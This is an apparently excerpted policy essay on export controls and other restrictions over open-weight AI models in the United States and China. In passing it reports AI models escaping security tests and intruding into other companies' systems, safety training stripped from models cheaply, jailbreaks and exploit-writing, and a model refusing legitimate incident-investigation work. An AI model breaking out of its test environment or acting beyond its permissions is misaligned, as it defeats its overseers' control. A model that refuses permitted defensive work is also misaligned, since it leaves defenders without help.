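The members of Congress who wanted controls on RISC-V were worried about China, not about individual criminals misusing the specification. With open models, people fear both that a rival state will gain capability and that anyone could misuse the model.

The RISC-V case is a fairly good guide to the first fear. A state that wants AI for its army and economy needs chips, electricity and engineers to run many thousands of copies and keep up with new models, just as a state that wants its own processors needs factories and design tools. A delay of some months or a higher cost per copy is a real loss to such a state. But limits that a developer builds into the public version may not affect it. Moonshot trained a version of K3.1 Pro without those limits, and the Chinese government could presumably ask for it.

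RISC-V offers little guidance on misuse, because an attacker needs only one copy of a model for a short time, and it need not be the latest model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested how much harm such an attacker could do. Firefox's developers often publish the code for a security fix before the corrected version reaches users. GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, worked backwards from these fixes to the flaws and wrote working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The attacks worked if a Firefox user clicked a link. At that price, the controls on advanced chips are hardly an obstacle to an attacker.

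Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker with a working exploit still has to set up a website and get victims to visit it. Earlier in the autumn, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, had leaked when it was announced in April. GLM 5.3 had since reached about the same level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster. Then a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October. Lambert mostly kept to the argument but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a long and expensive period of repairs.

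Lambert argues that open models also help defenders. A volunteer who maintains a small program can use GLM 5.3 to look for flaws before an attacker does. But defenders have to get the fix to every user, because attackers can still exploit anyone who has not installed it. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder, calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The October disclosures do not show which side gains more, because they cover only the flaws people found and not the harm attackers did with open models.

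The exception for gun files in American export law is a closer precedent for the fear of misuse. In one respect, those files are easier to control than K3. A 3D printer makes the same gun from the same file every time, so officials can describe what they want to ban, but the same K3 weights can be used to repair a browser or attack it, depending on the request.

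## American and Chinese controls on AI models

The United States first added AI models to its export rules in January 2025 but dropped the rule before anyone had to comply. In June 2026, it used a confidential letter to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. China proposed its own controls in October 2026. Neither government has imposed a general ban on publishing weights, but China's draft would require some developers to file with the state before publishing.

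### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, and it limited how much AI computing power most countries could import. It also added model weights to the Commerce Control List, under entry 4E091. The entry covered the private weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Sending those weights to any foreign country would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States or one of 18 allies.

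An Nvidia H100 chip performs up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and chips in a large training run might average 40% of that. At that rate, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Few companies had that many in early 2025, and probably no open-weight model had crossed the threshold.

The rule left published weights outside the EAR, where the existing exclusion for published material already put them. BIS judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling them would achieve little if foreigners could download something better. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open ones improved.

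The rule was never tested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it in the same rule that restricted foreign data centres. The Bureau noted in the repeal that it had never enforced the rule. It does not appear to have written a new entry for model weights.

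Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights, but a developer still needs a licence to send unpublished weights to a listed company, and BIS can send a letter requiring one for other transfers. The conclusion in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights is therefore right only about published weights. The Chinese scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, whom Cheung and Wang quote, wrote in June 2026 that a Chinese company that uploads weights to Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, counts as having published them under American law, and that the models can then spread around the world unhindered.

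### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic considered its Mythos model too good at hacking to release publicly without safeguards. The company gave early access to selected institutions, eventually in about 15 countries, so they could find flaws in their own software. It sold Fable 5 to the public.

On 12 June 2026, BIS sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the same kind of notice it had used to stop TSMC's shipments and the sale of chip-design software. The letter required a licence to send Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of the United States or to release them to foreign nationals anywhere. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says the government was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round the models' safeguards against hacking. The paper describes the order as the first American export control on an AI model itself.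 It was the first to take effect, but the Diffusion Rule had already included an entry for AI models, which was not enforced.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it briefly switched both models off for everyone, including users in the country that had imposed the export control.

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The letter relied mainly on § 744.22, which covers military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order cut off access for foreigners from every country, and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence work the models would support. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security.

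The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American AI companies are foreign-born, and that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most of the engineers out of their own models. They probably overestimate the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

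### Is answering a question an export?

Someone who uses Fable sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, but the model's weights never leave the data centre. The dispute was about whether this exchange could count as an export of the model.

Export controls are hard to apply to a user abroad because nothing controlled crosses the border. BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export. For a foreigner inside the United States, the government would need to show a "deemed export", which requires a release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it is not necessarily a release, because the technology itself stays hidden. A Fable user does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

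The government's best reply is probably that if a rival can distil Fable, by training a model on its answers, access to the answers may be almost as good as access to the technology. But a skilled engineer can work backwards from ordinary software's object code to something like the source code, and the deemed-export rule still leaves object code out. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not turn an answer into a release of the model. A company that distils Fable also gets only a model with some of the same abilities, and does not learn Fable's weights or design.

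Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who argues that the First Amendment does not generally protect weights, has suggested another theory, that an individual answer might be "technology" if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. If Fable told a foreigner how to make a controlled missile part, for example, Anthropic would clearly have released that information. The theory would avoid the question of whether access is a release, but it would justify controlling only particular answers, while the letter applied its requirement to the models as a whole.

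Commerce could instead have put the models on its control list. The Diffusion Rule's entry was still in the regulations that June, although the administration had renounced the rule a year earlier. The entry would not have helped much, because it covered the transfer of weights and not the use of a model over the internet. Treasury's sanctions cover some services, and its rules on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But sanctions law has its own exemption for informational materials, and Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

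The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the published exclusion, since anyone could buy access to Fable. This argument seems weaker than the others because Anthropic had made the service available to the public but kept the weights secret, and the order named the models.

Legion Legaltech sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that neither the statute nor the regulations treat access over the internet as a release, and that the models are informational materials. By 1 July, less than three weeks after the letter, Commerce had reversed its decision on Fable 5. The court then had much less reason to decide whether access can be an export, and the question remains open. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

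The order probably achieved little denial or delay. It stopped hostile users from exploiting the jailbreak through Anthropic's service while the models were off, which may have given the company time to repair its safeguards. A foreign government that had already collected Fable's answers for distillation could keep them.

### What foreign customers did next

The day after the order, the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The company said advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised one of its own models as free of export-control risk.

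Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to the American order. The advertising clearly was a response, but the models could not have been, because training a large language model takes longer than a day or two. GLM-5.2 was also a poor replacement for the ability that had worried the government. In the British and American testers' simulated attack, it got less than half as far as the leading American models.

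The most quoted figures on customers' move to open models come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 and about 61% of the tokens among its top models in 2026. But most of that growth came before the order. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese the week BIS sent the letter.

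Token counts also exaggerate the share of cheap models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output and Fable 5 cost $50. Suppose that every Chinese token on OpenRouter cost the first price and every other token the second. Chinese models with 61% of the tokens would then have earned only about 10% of the money:

0.61 × 3.48 ÷ (0.61 × 3.48 + 0.39 × 50) ≈ 0.10

The real share of spending is probably higher, since many American models are cheaper than Fable. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they use a service designed for switching between models. A bank with a long contract may instead buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud company.

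Download counts are even harder to interpret. In July an official at China's industry ministry put cumulative global downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). But a company may download the same model every time it starts a new server, and someone who downloads a model once may use it for years or never open it.

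Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order, which suggests that investors expected the company to gain customers. The order may not explain the whole rise, because the shares had already risen enormously since January and the company had just released a new model.

Some apparent examples of substitution began earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention that Singapore's national AI model uses Qwen, but Cheung and Wang cite a report of this from January, almost five months before the order. Singapore must have had other reasons, such as price or wanting to adapt the model. Customers could also move to another American company. Gordon reports that Japan was considering OpenAI for its cybersecurity.

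Tracking the same foreign customers over time would give better evidence. Anthropic could compare the share who returned when it restored Fable with the share of American customers who did, since the Americans had lost the same service but had less reason to fear another order. No one seems to have published such figures. The order may still have changed long-term plans, because a government choosing a model for its tax office would now have to consider that Washington might switch it off. That effect would take years to appear in usage data.

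### Washington after Kimi K3

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the American debate shifted from restricting exports of American models to restricting Chinese models in the United States. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) lists the measures under discussion in Washington. The administration was reportedly considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Seven senators asked the Commerce Department to scrutinise the models and cited the removal of Huawei equipment from American telephone networks.

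These proposals would restrict different things. An Entity List entry would require licences for exports to Moonshot, but it would not stop an American from downloading K3. Hosting liability would affect American cloud companies that rent out the model. Sanctions could interfere with payments and contracts, including the separate agreement that K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to make with Moonshot.

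Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations answered with a joint letter against broad restrictions on open models. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open weights increase competition and let customers keep control of their data instead of depending on one supplier. It concedes that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because the original developer cannot control them after release. The copy Microsoft published (2026) says the test of American leadership will be whether the country builds a strong open ecosystem, not any one frontier model.

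The signatories had commercial reasons to say this. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents computers to anyone who runs a model. But their position was awkward for a letter about American leadership, because the best open models were Chinese. Banning them would have protected American open models from stronger competitors but left American users with weaker models.

None of the broader measures appears to have taken effect by early December. According to Sharma, every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. The annual defence bill passed in December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma doubts that a general ban on downloads would be lawful. A purchasing rule avoids that problem because it restricts only what officials may use.

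Meanwhile, an executive order of 2 June created a voluntary 30-day review of the hacking ability of the most advanced American models before their release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models from American companies were exempt and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. If the exemption is as broad as reported, it is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can switch off a closed model if it discovers a problem, as Anthropic did, but the last chance to prevent misuse of an open-weight model is just before release, when the review would have taken place. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, because a review would have slowed American open models that were already behind the Chinese ones.

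On September 8th, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of training their models by distilling American ones on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The advisory does not prohibit anything. Distillation is a common technique and is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

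The advisory addressed open weights only indirectly. If Chinese companies need answers from closed American models to improve their open ones, blocking those answers would weaken the next open release without any control on publication. American officials and people close to the Chinese industry disagree about how large that effect would be. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an American official who said Washington considered training on those answers, known as distillation, the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three were anonymous, and the official had an interest in crediting American work for Chinese progress.

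### Beijing consults its AI companies

China's government had good reasons to let its companies publish model weights. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Cheung and Wang argue that open release partly makes up for this, because developers elsewhere improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. A Chinese ministry or bank can also run an open model on its own computers, where it can use confidential data and no supplier can cut off its access. The companies gained too. Li Zixuan, an executive at Z.ai, said that Americans "just don't accept" a Chinese company's online service, so Z.ai had to release its models openly to enter that market.

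An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models also carried little risk for China, because few people had enough computing power to threaten its security with them. That argument may hold for someone who wants to run thousands of copies, but it is much weaker for an attacker who needs only one copy on rented computers.

The Chinese government was nevertheless considering limits. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had been holding private talks since June, joined by China's state planning agency, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. In early July, Reuters reported that the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss foreign access to their most advanced models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the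 idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

Articles about these talks often mention a plan to divide models into three tiers. The plan came from Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, who presented it in May at a discussion organised by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court:

| Tier | Chen's proposed treatment |
|---|---|
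| Basic and general-purpose open technology | Developers file with the regulator |
| Strategic and frontier technology | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core technology affecting national security | No open release in principle, or only a very limited one |

The tiers were one scholar's proposal and never became government policy in that form. Others went further. Huang Li, whose research had state funding, wanted a list of models that nobody could publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the case for tiers to the public, which suggests some official interest.

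In a speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July, President Xi called for encouraging open source and also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two aims. Webster thought fear of dissidents was unlikely to lead to a ban, because the state already monitors the platforms they would have to use to organise. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen seemed more likely triggers. Chinese officials might also expect American companies to encounter new dangers about six months before Chinese companies do, which would give Beijing time to stop an open release. Beijing would not have that time if a danger appeared only after people outside the developer had modified the weights.

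### The draft catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Companies need a licence to export restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones at all. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists 23 of the 40 under AI, in the categories of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern medicine and solar panels.

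The catalogue is old, and Beijing has used it to control software before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue's restricted list. TikTok's owner then needed Beijing's permission to sell the app's recommendation algorithm, its most important part.

The draft's controls on a model depend partly on its training data. China's Data Security Law of 2021 distinguishes "core data", which concerns national security and the most important parts of the economy, from a broader category of "important data". The draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on core data and restrict exports of those trained on important data. Yuyuan Tantian, which discussed the draft with lawyers involved in the consultations, says these rules apply however small the model is. According to 华尔街见闻's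 *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the prohibited list also includes high-performance agents designed mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

Other entries depend on ability or size. Yuyuan Tantian gives three example thresholds: more than 10^26 computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and performance among the world's top ten. It does not explain how they combine. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) summarises the draft as restricting models above 2 trillion parameters.

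The choice of measure matters for Kimi K3. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of text, and K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. To reach 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have had to train it on about

10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens.

Developers that disclose training token counts have mostly reported 15 to 40 trillion for large models. K3 was therefore probably below the computing threshold that the Diffusion Rule also used, although further training after the main run would raise its total. But it has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the Chinese size threshold. A control based only on computing would probably not have covered K3, the model that started Washington's summer debate.

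Under a top-ten ranking, unlike a fixed threshold, a model could qualify when it came out and drop off the list a few months later as competitors overtook it. This fits MOFCOM's promise to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but a company could not tell whether it needed a licence without knowing how the ministry measured performance.

### Does publishing weights count as an export?

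Under the draft, publishing the weights of a restricted model would almost certainly count as an export. In answers to reporters published with the draft, the ministry lists "open-sourcing" AI technology among the kinds of technology export that would qualify for automatic licences and similar measures. It describes the result as *jí bào jí chū*, roughly meaning that a company may export as soon as it files.

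Although the text does not use the word "weights", Chinese companies normally use "open-source" to describe releases of weights. Yuyuan Tantian says that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered under the interim rules before completing open releases. Caixin also interprets the automatic licences as covering future open models.

The draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open source, academic papers or other means, so it would not cover models that companies have already published. A foreign company could keep using K3 even if the rules restricted later models. The automatic licence probably would not help a model in the prohibited category. A lawyer who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that companies may not export prohibited technologies.

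The ministry also explains which other ways of selling a model abroad would count. The table compares the draft with American law in early December 2026.

| What the company does | American rules | Chinese draft, for a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights for anyone | No licence | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Sends unpublished weights to a foreign customer | A licence if the customer, destination or use is restricted, or if BIS has sent a letter | An export that needs a licence |
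| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | As for a foreign customer | An export that may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Lets foreigners use the model over the internet | Generally not considered an export, except in the June order | Not an export |

BIS and China's MOFCOM made opposite choices about online access. BIS tried to stop foreigners from using a model whose weights stayed in the United States. MOFCOM would let foreigners use even a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the technology stays in China. MOFCOM's position fits the ordinary meaning of "export" better. It also suits Chinese companies that want to earn money abroad, but it offers no protection against distillation.

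Both countries treat a private transfer more strictly than publication. Moonshot, for example, would need an ordinary licence to license a restricted model to one Malaysian bank and install it on the bank's servers, but approval would be automatic if it released the same model to everyone, including the bank. MOFCOM says this is meant to support open-source innovation and that most AI technologies will remain free to export.

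Under the Chinese system, a developer would still have to identify itself to the ministry before publishing, and officials could end automatic approval by changing the list of eligible cases. An American developer can post weights without telling anyone, and BIS would have to write a new exception to the exclusion for published material to prevent this.

Two entries concern misuse more directly. The draft would prohibit exporting technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that Z.ai was releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 at about the time the draft came out. GLM-5.3 is the model that wrote the attacks on Firefox. It is unclear whether the entries cover general-purpose models that can write malicious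 code or only specialised tools. If they cover general-purpose models, the prohibition could bar the open release of most future Chinese models that are good at programming, which would contradict the ministry's stated support for open source. The ministry therefore probably intends to cover only specialised tools, in which case the entries would do little about the misuse of open models.

### The draft and the interim rule

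The public could comment until 15 November. The draft does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Adoption that quickly would be unusual, since the ministries took about a year to finish the revision they proposed in December 2022 and about six months to finish the one they proposed in January 2025.

One requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the listed technologies. This covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and sales that put a technology's Chinese owner under foreign control. The company must name the recipient and the destination country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the price. These requirements make sense for a contract with one customer, but a free download is open to anyone and has no price.

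Registration does not seem to have delayed open releases much. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing. The state broadcaster, which owns the account, was trying to reassure the industry, so it had reason to choose two easy cases. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out that people abroad were using DeepSeek's models long before this.

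A stronger example followed on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is a further-trained version of K3 and presumably the same size, so it would exceed the draft's threshold of 2 trillion parameters. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot cut hacking material from the model's training at the ministry's request.

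## What each kind of control could do about open AI models

Governments have tried or considered six kinds of control for open models. One is China's rule that companies must register before publishing. The others limit who may work on a model, withdraw the services around it, restrict computing power, ban the model's use within the country, or rely on the terms of its licence. The earlier cases give some idea of how each would work, though a control that slows a rival state may do nothing to stop a lone attacker, and vice versa.

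### Review or licensing before release

A review requires the developer to submit a model for testing and keep the weights private until a regulator approves them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that nobody can reverse a release. A regulator can therefore correct a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken approval.

The nearest precedent is the encryption licensing of the 1990s, which held back large American companies but not free software or foreign programmers. If AI followed the same pattern, a national review would bind domestic developers while foreign ones kept publishing. But one programmer could write the encryption program PGP, whereas training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so a regulator would have far fewer developers to watch. Reviews in the countries where those developers are based could cover nearly all of them. Hedlin (2026)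 notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are currently Chinese. Beijing could therefore review more of them than Washington could.

China already screens AI services for compliance with its censorship rules before the public may use them. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* calls this system easy to adapt to safety. That may be optimistic, because checking whether a model avoids forbidden topics is much simpler than finding out whether it can break into a company's network.

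The American review is voluntary and reportedly exempts open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for ending that exemption and banning models that fail the review. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy thinks that version should still face the same tests.

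The usual objection is that users can strip the safeguards from a published model, so the version that passed the test is not the one criminals will use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. MacCarthy replies that closed models have the same weakness, and the experiment did succeed on a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune. But OpenAI can inspect what customers submit for fine-tuning and close their accounts, and nobody can do that to people who fine-tune a downloaded model on their own computers. A better answer is to remove an open model's safeguards before testing it, and to approve the release only if the result is tolerable.

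An American licensing system would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, but they classify a restriction on open release as a prior restraint.

### Limits on who may contribute

Limits on contributors would require domestic engineers and companies to get permission to work with certain foreigners. Officials would have to monitor technical discussions as well as shipments. Congress proposed such limits for RISC-V, but BIS never adopted them. When Linux removed its Russian maintainers, Russia lost influence over the kernel but could still use the software.

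Judging by these cases, an open project would continue without the excluded people. This is even more likely for AI models, because they have few outside contributors to exclude. Thousands of people write Linux together, but usually one company trains a model and publishes it when it is finished, and outsiders mostly build on the published model. They have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Forbidding Americans to build on Qwen would leave Qwen itself unchanged.

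The largest American contribution to Chinese models may be unwilling, through distillation. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, reports that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, few enough to pass for an ordinary programmer's use, so they would have been hard to spot individually. Stout wants closed developers to police distillation because the company that sells access can compare payment details and patterns of use across accounts.

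Nobody knows how much this would slow the next open model. Moonshot denies distilling Kimi K3 from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who judged from the dates that Claude Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher".

### Withdrawal of hosting and support

A government could order download sites to remove a model and cloud companies to stop renting out ready-made copies. The companies would have to keep searching for copies under new names.

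Huawei lost most of its foreign phone sales after Google withdrew its apps, which needed Google's servers and permission. GitHub's restrictions, however, left public code available in Iran, and that code did not need GitHub. A model is like the public code because a copy would work without updates or support. Someone could copy all of Kimi K3 to another server in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection.

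MacCarthy expects a ban on hosting to achieve more. He argues that bad actors would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on an American cloud service, and that American law can reach both. He expects a ban to push dangerous models underground, where ordinary users would avoid them. His argument is reasonable for the largest models, because few criminals own the 16 advanced chips that K3 needs. But they could rent chips from a small foreign company or run a smaller model at home. One of MacCarthy's own comparisons is the underground trade in stolen credit cards, which serves criminals fairly well. Withdrawing hosting would probably reduce casual misuse but do little against a determined attacker.

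### Control of chips and remote computing

Chip controls apply to chipmakers, foundries and data centres. To enforce them, officials have to trace the chips and find out who really owns the customers. These controls kept Russia from building a modern processor industry. They have slowed China and raised its costs but have not stopped it. Judging by these cases, chip controls would make training the next AI model slower and more expensive, but some chips would steadily get past them.

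They predict much less about misuse of a model that is already public, since an attacker needs only one copy.

Gomes wants to move the control into the chips. A secure part of each chip would produce a signed record of what the chip was running, a process called attestation. Chips could limit the computing power available to any work that lacked this record. Weights could then circulate freely while inspectors watched the computers that ran them. An international body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would oversee the system. Gomes does not expect hardware to be enough. The paper compares hardware, software, institutions and legal liability as defences against five threats, including distillation and large-scale misuse, and finds that none protects against all five.

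The chips already in use lack the features the proposal needs, as Gomes acknowledges, and Chinese chipmakers would have to adopt them too. Small models run on gaming computers, which nobody is likely to inspect. A signed record could show which model a chip had run, but probably not what the user was doing with it. Attestation therefore seems more useful for checking an agreement about large training runs than for catching attackers. It could also create new weaknesses, as export-grade encryption did.

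### Bans on using foreign open models at home

A domestic ban applies to a country's own companies and public bodies. To enforce it, officials have to find out which model each product runs. Russia's 2022 order against foreign software in critical infrastructure helped Russian suppliers, but Windows remained common elsewhere. A ban on Chinese models would probably be uneven too. Government agencies and large suppliers would comply, while smaller companies could keep private copies.

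Such a ban doesn't stop a rival state or a foreign attacker from using the model, but it can protect domestic users from the model's own flaws. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a proposal from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 by the security company CrowdStrike. The model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

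CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department first test Chinese models and publish the results within days. It would then write standards, which cloud companies might adopt voluntarily and government contracts could later require. Finally, it could use its powers over foreign information technology to bar American companies from hosting certain Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services. Commerce used those powers in 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and in January 2025 against internet-connected Chinese cars. CNAS accepts that no ban can recall weights people have already downloaded.

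The Kaspersky ban is a weaker precedent than it looks. Antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker, so a ban soon makes existing copies less useful. But a downloaded model keeps working without any support from China, and its owner can retrain and rename it.

A ban would also take a useful tool from people defending against cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems after escaping from a test. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators first tried Claude, which refused much of the work because it treated studying an attack like launching one. They then got useful help from a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model.

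### Restrictions written into model licences

Everyone who downloads a model must follow its licence, but the developer has to enforce it, normally by suing. A government can use licences as a control only if it makes developers include certain terms.

Google's contracts with phone makers are the closest precedent. They worked because Google could refuse to supply its apps. The developer of an open model has nothing left to withhold once the weights are public, so a licence mainly restrains companies that are easy to find and have money to lose. K3's licence, for example, requires any company that sells access to AI models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Amazon would probably comply, but a clause against hacking would not deter someone already prepared to commit a crime.

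The table summarises the six controls.

| Control | Who must comply | Nearest precedent | Effect on a rival state | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Developers in the country | Encryption licences, which missed free software | Small, because a state can ask its own developers for unpublished models | Large if every leading open developer faces a review, otherwise small |
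| Limits on contributors | Domestic engineers, and closed developers in the case of distillation | Linux, which Russia kept using | Some delay if distillation matters | Small |
| Withdrawal of hosting | Download sites and cloud companies | GitHub in Iran, where public code stayed available | Almost none | Fewer casual users |
| Chips and remote computing | Chipmakers, foundries and data centres | Russian processors, which lost their factory | Fewer copies and a slower next model | Small |
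| Ban on use at home | Domestic companies and agencies | Russia's order against foreign software, which only partly replaced it | None | Protects domestic users from flawed models, but not from attackers |
| Licence terms | Everyone who downloads the model | Google's contracts, which worked because Google could withhold its apps | None | Restrains large companies only |

### Where the proposals disagree

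Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if they are applied at the right chokepoints. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The Huawei case contradicts this, because Google's apps are software. A chokepoint exists wherever the supplier keeps something that the user continues to need. Chips meet that test, as do the answers of closed models if open developers really depend on them, but published weights do not. Khawam's position is therefore more convincing than R Street's, but it leaves few places where export controls could work.

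Stout would give up even the chip controls, which the essay considers little more than "expensive speed bumps", while CNAS wants to tighten them and impose sanctions for distillation. Stout concedes that orders aimed at services and transactions, including the kind CNAS proposes, would have the best chance in court, but expects a ban on Chinese models mainly to protect a few American companies. Brookings makes a similar argument from electric cars. High American tariffs on Chinese cars left American buyers with higher prices and less choice, while the cars spread quickly in other countries.

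These objections are stronger on competition than on misuse. Stout wants companies to watch how customers use their online services, but nobody can watch a model that runs on an attacker's own computer. Brookings argues that outsiders can examine open models more easily than closed ones. That helps them find faults, but it does not stop anyone from doing harm with a model that works well.

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes export controls because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. But it would let only vetted researchers use the most dangerous models, such as those that could help design biological weapons. Its position is closer to MacCarthy's than to Stout's, because it and MacCarthy would both judge a model by what it can do and restrict the most dangerous ones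 for everybody.

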